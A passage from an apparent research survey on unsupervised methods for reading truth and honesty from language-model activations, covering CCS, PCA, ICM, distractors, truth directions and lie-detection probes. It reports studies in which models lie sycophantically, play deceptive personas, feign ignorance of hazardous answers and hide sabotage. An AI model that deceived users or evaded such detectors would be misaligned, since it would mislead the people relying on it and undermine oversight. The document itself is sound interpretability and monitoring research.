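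Qiu and colleagues also found a case where coherence did better than asking a model directly. They had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems, then scored both with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped predict one another. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests agreement across questions can carry information that single judgements lack.

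On the sceptical reading, ICM elicits the meaning of a familiar word. Pretraining text is full of people calling claims true or false and advice helpful or harmful. A prompt that ends in "True" or "False", or asks which response is "more helpful, harmless, and honest", therefore names a concept that the model has seen people apply many times. People would in effect have supplied the labels already, in the pretraining text, and the poem test would have failed because the prompt didn't name the preference.

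*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) supports this with evidence from another task, using language models to detect illicit promotion in text. Given 32 examples without labels, Mistral could not reliably infer what to detect. With fewer than 16 labelled examples, meaningful label words worked best, while meaningless or swapped ones did poorly. ICM starts its search with only eight examples, labelled at random, so at that stage the model has to rely mostly on what the label words mean.

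ICM also works where the right answer is a matter of opinion. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to everyday moral claims, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice. With the same "True" and "False" labels as for TruthfulQA, ICM's answers matched human judgements at least 81% of the time in all four models tested. The data set's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, not a standard of right and wrong. The same labels thus picked out facts in one data set and common opinion in the other, which fits how people ordinarily use the word "true".

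Defenders of ICM can reply that nobody labelled the claims, and that a person can know what a word means without knowing where it applies. People understand "written by a man", but they guess correctly only 60% of the time whether a man wrote a blog post. If ICM merely repeated human judgements about blog posts, it should have been about as inaccurate.

The reply rebuts the claim that ICM can only copy its judges, but the gender task is a favourable case. Pretraining text presumably contains many posts in which authors mention their own gender, so the model can learn from those facts instead of from readers' guesses. For an unsettled scientific question, the text contains only opinions. The gender task also left ICM little room to improve, since Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the prompt alone and about 78% with correct labels.

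Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles and to check that the model interprets it as intended. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapped labels often follow a more salient feature than the concept named in the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their techniques to extract superhuman knowledge from very capable models, because a false belief that people hold consistently could be as salient as the truth.

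## Which concept an unsupervised method picks out

Several concepts can fit an unsupervised method's objective equally well. The method then tends to return the most salient one, the one that stands out most in the activations or predictions it works on. For methods that look for the direction of greatest variance, salience has an exact definition, so we can calculate when the method will pick out truth.

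### Two features in competition

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. To use it on contrast pairs, we normalise the activations as for CCS, subtract each "No" activation from its "Yes" partner, and apply PCA to the differences. The salience of a feature is the variance of these differences along the feature's direction.

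Suppose each difference is

*d* = *a*·*t*·*u* + *b*·*s*·*v* + noise,

where *t* is +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The distractor *s* is also +1 or −1, and could record which answer a professor endorsed. The directions *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length 1, and the positive numbers *a* and *b* set how strongly each feature appears. If *t* and *s* are independent, each is +1 half the time, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction, then the variance along a direction at an angle φ from *u* towards *v* is

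*a*² cos²φ + *b*² sin²φ + σ².

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the variance is 1 + σ² along *u* and 4 + σ² along *v*, so the first principal component is *v*. PCA therefore labels the questions according to the professor, and its labels match the truth half the time. A probe trained on labels could read the truth from the activations, but more unlabelled data only makes PCA more likely to choose *v*.

With *a* = *b* = 1, the variance is 1 + σ² at every angle, so chance variation in the sample determines the component's direction. If there is no noise, even a tiny chance correlation between *t* and *s* turns the component by 45 degrees. The resulting mix of *t* and *s* matches the truth on about half the questions and is zero on the rest.

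Real distractors are often correlated with truth, which makes the failure harder to notice. Let *s* be popular opinion, which is right on 90% of the questions, and keep *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The first component now tilts a little towards *u*. Without noise, its value is 0.40*t* + 1.84*s*, which always has the same sign as *s*. The method is therefore 90% accurate on truth, and it is wrong on exactly the questions that most people get wrong.

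### How much of CCS is variance

In practice, CCS comes close to maximising variance, though it does not do so explicitly. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that in the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and PCA on the same pair differences averaged 69.2%. A related method, based on linear discriminant analysis, averaged 69.8%.

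The similarity has a mathematical explanation. Let *X* and *Y* be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*].

The first two terms are large when scores are extreme, which is roughly what the confidence loss favors. The last term adds to the variance when the two versions get opposite scores, which is roughly what the consistency loss favors. Emmons concludes that most of the method's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. The small remaining gap between CCS and PCA might come from the adjustable threshold in CCS, which the PCA version lacks, rather than from the consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

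The 97% figure makes the methods look closer than they are, because guessing gets 50% and calibrated prompting got 67.2%. PCA improved on calibrated prompting by 2 points and CCS by 4. The comparison also depends on which token's activation the methods use. Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on Llama-2-7B, using either the answer word or the full stop after it. The table gives each method's accuracy on three data sets, with the median over random starts for CCS.

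| Data set | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 92% | 56% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 94% | 93% | 53% |

At the full stop, some other feature evidently varies more than truth, but CCS still finds truth. So CCS is not equivalent to PCA, even though the confidence loss biases it towards high-variance directions.

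Schouten and Bloem instead propose looking for relative consistency, which means that along a good direction, the sum of a pair's two activations should vary little compared with the activations themselves. Two methods built on this idea scored between 93% and 99% at the full stop on the same three data sets. Relative consistency rules out features that stay the same within a pair, but not a distractor that reverses within the pair as truth does.

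### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added such distractors to the prompts to test whether the methods would pick them out instead of truth. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and fitted each method from 50 random starting points.

In the simplest experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a verdict, "positive" or "negative". A random half of the pairs had the word "Banana" added after the verdict, and the other half had "Shed". PCA and k-means, a clustering method, sorted the pairs by the added word and did no better than chance on the reviews. CCS gave mixed results, and many of its probes detected the added word perfectly.

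This is puzzling at first, because both members of a pair end in the same word, which ought to cancel when we subtract one from the other. The explanation is that the model can also represent a combination of the word and the verdict. Let *p* be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let *w* be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product *p*·*w*, which is a version of XOR, takes these values:

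| Added word | Verdict "positive" | Verdict "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The product changes sign within each pair, so the differences fall into two groups, one for each word. Normalisation does not remove it, because the product averages zero within the "positive" texts and within the "negative" ones. Truth has the same form, since a verdict is correct when it matches the review, so a rule that removed every such product would also remove truth.

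Experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) suggest that a model can compute whether exactly one of two features is present, even when this seems useless. Marks had run them to disprove the idea. The tests used statements about cities and their negations, with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, even after Marks subtracted the averages for negated and unnegated statements separately. The effect may be weaker in some models, since someone who tried a similar test on another model reported at most 75% accuracy.

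In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each prompt. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and mostly failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The researchers note that the probes might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the final verdict, so the result does not prove that the methods found a representation of what Alice believes.

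A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to name the topic of a text from the DBpedia data set. The examples in the prompt showed an anti-capitalist Alice who refuses to answer "company" even when it is correct. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, but they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

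Other results were also more favourable to truth. Even with "Banana" and "Shed" added to the DBpedia prompts, the right answer was still the strongest feature in Chinchilla, and PCA still found it. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, and was clearly influenced by Alice's opinion only after she had repeated it several times.

### The same knowledge under three prompts

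Ordinary changes in a prompt's wording can also change which feature an unsupervised method picks out. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The instructions made unsupervised methods more accurate on Chinchilla, whether or not the prompt included a fictional Professor Smith who was supposed to follow them. The differences were less systematic on other models.

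*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, reports a similar experiment on Mistral-7B with claims chosen to trick models. Its numbers separate what the activations contain from what stands out in them:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
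| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

With labels, truth was equally easy to read under all three prompts, but the instructions made it more salient. This is encouraging because a prompt can make an unsupervised method work almost as well as a labelled one. But the researchers needed the right answers to tell which prompt did this.

### Cancelling a distractor

Cluster normalisation, the main proposal of Laurito and colleagues, removes distractors without anyone naming them. It first averages the two activations in each pair. Truth should cancel in this average, because one member of the pair is true and the other false, but the effect of the word "Banana" remains. An algorithm then groups similar averages into clusters. Within each cluster, the method subtracts the average "positive" activation from each "positive" activation, and does the same for the "negative" ones. If every text in a cluster ends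 in "Banana", the product *p*·*w* equals *p* there, so this subtraction removes the product.

The results for Mistral-7B on film reviews were:

| Distractor | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |

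Three of the four gains are large. Laurito and colleagues found that distractions affected the probes less than in the original experiments. With the usual normalisation, only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, though most no longer found the sentiment. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the DBpedia result with any of the three models they tried. Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of prompt wording, and they say it cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model simulates. Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalisation on mathematics problems in which the prompt reported a professor's opinion, and found no appreciable improvement.

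### When most answers are the same

Normalisation can also remove the part of the activations that represents truth. If "Yes" is the right answer to every question, every "Yes" version is true, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation also subtracts what those versions share by being true. The original CCS experiments avoided this problem by balancing the two answers, as Angsten and Hays (2023) explain in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*.

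In the two-feature example, if a fraction *q* of the right answers are "Yes", the variance of *t* is 4*q*(1 − *q*), so the salience of truth falls from *a*² to 4*q*(1 − *q*)*a*². An 80 to 20 split leaves 64% of that salience, a 90 to 10 split leaves 36%, and a 99 to 1 split leaves 4%. Angsten and Hays found that CCS performed considerably worse once the split reached about 80 to 20 on film reviews, and 90 to 10 on a data set about whether one sentence implies another.

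Cluster normalisation can remove information about truth along with an opinion if the two are correlated. The experiments assigned Alice's opinions at random, but a real expert would usually be right. If she were right 90% of the time, 90% of the questions in each cluster would have the same right answer. By the same calculation, normalising within clusters would then remove 64% of the variance due to truth.

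Unbalanced data are common in the applications that motivate this research. Someone looking for sabotage by an AI system will have thousands of harmless examples and perhaps no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of unbalanced data with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers instead of these sequences reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Performance was already low with balanced data, which they attribute to salient features such as length.

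On school mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than with balanced data, as the theory predicts. When every solution was wrong, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better. The theory predicts failure here too, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising without explaining it. One possible reason is that some wrong answers are more obviously wrong than others. The formula treats truth as either +1 or −1, but if the model represents some wrong solutions as more false than others, this variation remains after normalisation and lies along the truth direction. Correct solutions may vary less in this way.

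### Distractors closer to real use

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues also tested how well prompting, bootstrapping and probes work on Llama 3.1 8B with more natural distractors. Each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and they attached a distractor to one of the two at random. In the sycophancy condition, the user was unsure but mentioned that a professor had given the chosen solution's answer. In the other conditions, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense.

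The professor's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with altered punctuation, and most stayed within 2 points with altered tense. A distractor can therefore appear in every example and barely reduce accuracy.

Two existing data sets already contained strong distractors. One of them, LIAR, consists of political statements rated for factual accuracy, and the version used here also had labels for political leaning that were uncorrelated with accuracy. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, as it should. Nearly every method still did so when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. This may be partly because the model lacked the outside knowledge needed to judge accuracy, whereas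 leaning is often apparent from the wording.

That explanation is less plausible for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, because both competing features, sexual explicitness and toxicity, are visible in the text. When the task was to label sexually explicit comments, the labels from every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

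A further experiment mixed mathematical claims with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the mathematics scores. This share approaches 100% if the opinions all get the same middling score, and is 50% if the two kinds of claim have the same score distribution. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics well. CCS largely learned to tell mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting came to label all the liberal answers correct. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, but if a method is equally confident where there is no fact to know, a confident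 score on a real question would be just as hard to interpret.

Two remedies helped on some tests, but neither was reliable across them. The first combines many probes in case the most salient feature is the wrong one. Canavan and colleagues added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components, and weighted each probe by its agreement with the rest or its accuracy on easy labelled comparisons. On LIAR, ensembles of principal components were the only methods that avoided following political leaning when the question was about accuracy, but on Civil Comments they still followed toxicity. The second remedy trains a single probe on the CCS objective and the easy labels together.

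### Was truth salient, or did the benchmarks make it so?

An optimistic reading of these experiments is that truth is usually salient enough for an unsupervised method to find. Adding "Banana" after half of the questions is artificial, and changing the tense had little effect. Better instructions made truth more salient, and training a model to follow instructions seemed to protect it from some distractors. The original CCS experiments also covered ten data sets that other people had built for other purposes.

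But those experiments balanced the answers, as normalisation requires, and many of the tasks have few other prominent features that a method could pick out instead of truth. In a set of film reviews, for example, the most obvious difference between texts is whether the writer liked the film, which also decides the right answer. When Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on nine standard data sets, using the answer word, it was reliably accurate on five. On the other four, its accuracy averaged between 54% and 79% and varied widely with the random start.

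Canavan and colleagues selected their data sets too, because they expected competing features to cause trouble. Their results therefore show that unsupervised methods can pick out natural distractors instead of truth, but not how often. Nobody has tested these methods on a representative sample of the tasks people would need them for. For now, the pessimistic reading fits those tasks better. People have little need for an unsupervised method on balanced sets of film reviews, and the malware experiment, which is closest to the intended use, gave poor results even when the data were balanced.

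### Predicting salience in advance

Canavan and colleagues infer that a professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation, and punctuation more salient than tense, based on how much each one reduced accuracy. This ranking is a reasonable hypothesis, but using it to explain the same drops in accuracy would be circular. A real prediction would require estimating *a* and *b* for a given model, prompt and data set before comparing the method's answers with the truth.

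*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) cites work by Saxe and colleagues showing that a model learns a feature earlier when that feature accounts for more of the variation in the training data. The paper proposes that a model encodes the language of a text strongly when the language is easy to detect and knowing it helps prediction. If this holds for other features, a model should encode political leaning and sentiment more strongly than factual accuracy, which is useful for prediction but much harder to detect.

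A model can also learn a feature well without representing it prominently. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of nested brackets. They saw no clear relation between how accurately a network had learned a feature and how much of the variance in its representations the feature explained, although accuracy varied so little that they could have missed one. Truth will not necessarily be more prominent in a more capable model, even if that model has learned more facts.

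Combined features such as *p*·*w* add to the difficulty. Marks points out that if they were as salient as simple ones, probes trained on labels would often fail completely on new data. For example, a probe trained to detect truth only on statements about geography could rely equally on truth and on the XOR of truth and "about geography", and the two would cancel on any other subject. Probes usually generalise better than that, so models presumably represent simple features more strongly. Participants in the discussion suggested that the combinations are weak by-products of other computations, or that models devote less capacity to them because they are less useful, but neither suggestion quantifies how strongly a model represents any particular feature.

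Researchers can already measure part of the competition between directions without labels. Schouten and Bloem score each direction by how strongly it reverses within pairs, and they found that CCS was unreliable on data sets where no single direction stood out. If the top two scores are similar, the choice between those directions may be nearly arbitrary. A single dominant score doesn't show which concept the method has found, because *v* stands out as clearly when *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 as *u* does when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

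## Whether a model has one concept of truth

The salience calculation used a single truth direction, *u*, for every question. Any search for "the" truth direction involves the same assumption. But a model could represent true geography along one direction and true arithmetic along another, or represent whether a claim is true separately from whether the model is being honest. Experiments since 2023 suggest that large models have some truth directions that many kinds of claims share and others that are narrower, and that the choice of data affects which ones a probe finds.

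### The case for a general direction

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements, such as ones that place cities in countries. They found that the probes also worked on other topics and sentence structures, and generalised better in larger models. Sturgeon and colleagues recount that Li and colleagues, also in 2023, made models more truthful by pushing their activations along a direction like those the probes find.

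Negation was the main exception, as Levinstein and Herrmann had found. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure with two directions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for one with "not" in it. In their account, truth contributes

*t*·*g* + *t*·*p*·*r*

to the activation, where *g* is the general truth direction and *r* is a direction whose meaning depends on the "not". The product *t*·*p* records whether the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. For "The Sun is not a planet", for example, it is −1.

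Affirmative statements thus vary along *g* + *r* and negated ones along *g* − *r*. If *g* and *r* are perpendicular, a probe along *g* + *r* gives a negated statement the score *t*(‖*g*‖² − ‖*r*‖²), so when *r* is longer than *g*, it scores true negated statements below false ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports almost exactly this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is chance). The affirmative direction reached 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

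Vicidomini also looked for the direction without using labels for which statements were true. The data were pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and the method took the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. This direction is the same whichever statement is subtracted from the other, so the method needs no labels within pairs, although whoever wrote the pairs had to know the facts. When affirmative and negated pairs were mixed, the direction had a cosine of 0.959 with *r* and only 0.157 with *g*. It tracked whether a sentence would be true without its "not", because that feature varied more than truth did.

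How much each direction explains also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, *r* explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and *g* about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers *g* explained more than *r*. From layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities misclassified nearly all of the negated versions. The pair of directions therefore seems to be a stage in the model's computation. A plausible explanation is that early layers register that Paris goes with France, and later layers apply the "not".

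Probes failed on harder statements even with a better choice of layer. One task used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best probes were nearly perpendicular to those for the statements alone. All four of their models had nine billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may do better.

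### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, proposes that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist, which would explain both the successes and the failures. The main experiments tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Probes scored above 0.95 within each kind and transferred well among the five.

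The same probes scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed a relevant degree and favoured a particular answer. They counted the response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The second kind used the prompt about pretending to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

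The second failure is weak evidence against a general truth direction. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, a model that states what it believes is honest, whatever the user expected. A probe trained on this data set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, as expected if it had learned to label true statements as lies. The sycophancy result is more troubling, but it could also be consistent with a general truth direction. When a mathematician disagrees with it, the model might revise its best guess. Its new answer would then be sincere, and a truth probe should not flag it. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its belief throughout.

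A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one domain had failed to find it. But if each domain had its own truth direction, and statements from other domains did not vary along it, the sum of those directions would also classify every domain correctly, without corresponding to anything the model computes. Good transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of shared structure, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

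To separate general directions from narrow ones, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained again. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a scenario about insider trading. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain but near chance in others. A second method, which erased everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth, preserved some of the transfer between other kinds and eliminated the rest. They estimate that most of the capacity lies in directions shared by three to six domains.

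### Comparing two truth directions

Whether two probes count as similar depends on how one measures the angle between them. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, although the activations in these experiments varied appreciably in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. For probes *w* and *w′*, the similarity is

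*w*ᵀΣ*w′* / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* · *w′*ᵀΣ*w′*).

This measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one data set would do on another (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This makes its success less surprising, because a probe will work on that data if its scores rise and fall with those of a probe already known to work there. Computing the measure requires training that second probe, which requires labels.

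Another advantage of the weighted similarity is that it is a correlation between scores, so an invertible change of coordinates leaves it unchanged, although the ordinary cosine can change. If truth and opinion are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is 0 in both of the models whose truth and opinion probes had cosines of 0 and −0.71.

### Training moves the directions

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes how these directions relate. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the pretrained versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together.

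Further training can move a truth direction much more than role-play does. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In Llama 3.3 70B, the truth probes before and after this training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. The training moved falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities 0.28 toward "true" on the false-to-true scale. Historical role-play training moved the characters' falsehoods by 0.05, and a more intensive form of character training moved them by 0.12.

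| Training | Rise in truth score | Model defended the falsehood when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Historical role-play | 0.05 | 14% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

After character training, the model defended its character's falsehoods slightly more often than it defended falsehoods after emergent misalignment, but the probe's output shifted less than half as much. Either the probe misses part of what the model has come to believe, or a model can keep defending a claim without believing it. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

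### Deception, knowledge and the words of a denial

Deception has several components, which further complicates a search for honesty. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios that contained a fact, then asked about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it a motive. At layer 35, the deception directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

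Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception were at best 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. The instructed direction was better for steering, however. It raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. The most effective steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate. Luikham studied one model and relied on another model's judgements of what was deceptive, but the results suggest that the best direction for detecting deception may not be the best one for controlling it.

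In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (November 2026) separated playing a deceptive character from knowing the answer. They built a persona direction by averaging a model's activations while it played deceptive characters and subtracting the average for honest ones. This uses no labelled lies, though someone has to choose the characters. They tested the direction on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models.

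When Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it could answer, an earlier version of the direction usually ranked honest and dishonest replies in the wrong order (AUROC 0.148). Adding characters who feign ignorance improved the ranking, but the new direction responded to the words of a denial rather than to whether the denial was a lie. At Llama's middle layer, every persona direction scored within the range of random directions on 190 replies that all read "I do not know the answer.", 78 of which were lies.

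Al Zami and colleagues then built a knowledge direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question, so the wording of the reply could not distinguish the two groups. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. It may partly reflect the type of question, since a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. Adding the two directions ranked lies better than a supervised probe at the same depth on all four models, but both methods were close to chance on one of them.

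The result illustrates why "honesty" is hard to isolate. "I do not know" is an honest answer only when the model doesn't know. A direction that represents only knowledge would not mark a confident, correct answer as honest, and a direction that represents only deceptive roles can fail to detect a lie whose wording looks innocent.

### Whether the answer depends on the truth direction

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tests whether a model's answers depend on its truth direction. When asked to play a European scholar living in 1500, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, up from 3% to 6% without the persona, and the truth probes' readings shifted with their answers. But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%.

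Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. So even a probe that predicts the answers very well may have little to do with how the model produces them. The test covers only linear directions, and Ghosh is less certain of the mechanism than of the effect. Other directions left in place by the removal could also carry the same information.

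These readings seem to conflict with the small shift that Sturgeon and colleagues found after role-play training, partly because the experiments compare different things. In their experiment too, personas lowered the probe's scores less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for similar falsehoods the character would have rejected. The probe therefore responds somewhat to the character's views, even when falsehoods the character would have believed still score closer to "false" than to "true".

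Ying and colleagues tested narrow and general truth directions by steering Llama 8B, adding the directions to its activations as it processed right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the narrow directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect outputs. But these effects are small, and the general direction came partly from sycophancy data, which had little to do with the factual questions. The narrow sycophancy direction lowered the ratio even more. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that this general direction is poor for steering, and weaker evidence that the model doesn't use a general concept of truth.

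### What would count as a belief

Asking a model questions is a hard way to find out whether it has one concept of truth, because it can treat everything in a prompt as part of a game. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that no prompt, however clever, avoids this problem. Economists sometimes measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Herrmann and Levinstein, therefore turns to the model's internal states and sets four standards for calling one a belief.

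| Standard | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct verdicts on questions the model should be able to answer | "Paris is in France" scores as false |
| Coherence | Verdicts that roughly obey logic and survive rewording | "Seven is larger than two" scores as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false |
| Uniformity | One way of reading verdicts that works across subjects | The "true" end of the direction switches between geography and arithmetic |
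| Use | The model relies on the verdicts, as one relies on beliefs, to decide what to write | Reversing the verdict on "Umbrellas keep people dry" does not affect its advice for a rainy day |

Each standard is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not think any one of them is enough. Accuracy cannot distinguish truth from easily checked truth, because the two coincide on any test set that people can label. Coherence is not enough either, because many sets of claims are coherent, including false ones. The experiments above suggest that large models do well on accuracy for simple facts. The evidence on uniformity is mixed, and the evidence on use is weakest.

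Herrmann and Levinstein accept that perhaps nothing in a language model meets the standards, and they think it would then be much less helpful to speak of the model's beliefs. They reject the stronger sceptical argument that a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs at all. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people still track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. A network might similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

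*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) bases another sceptical argument on Alfred Tarski's proof that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth. Consider the sentence "The probe scores this sentence as false." It is true if the probe scores it as false, and false if the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. But this argument rules out only a probe that is correct on every sentence, which few people need. It gives no reason to expect errors on sentences about cats or the aether, and the same argument applies to any other method of sorting sentences into true and false.

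Behavioural evidence is more favourable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) infers a single number from a model's outputs, interprets it as a degree of belief, and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions are useful for highly capable models, and predictability generally rises with capability. This supports describing models as having beliefs, but it doesn't show that a single direction stores them, because a model could act on a stable degree of belief that it represents differently in different subjects.

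It may also be unclear whose beliefs a probe reads. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, a probe might read the Assistant's beliefs, another character's, or information that all the characters draw on.

A family of related directions can still be useful. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity for practical reasons, so a collection of directions could meet the requirement if researchers knew which direction to use for each kind of statement. Vicidomini's results give some sign of such order. Across 14 small models, the pattern of similarities between truth directions for different categories of fact was alike in all 91 pairs of models. A probe that combines several directions may also work well for monitoring,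 even if the model never combines them. A detector still needs testing on the kind of lie it is meant to catch, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Consequences for a search without labels

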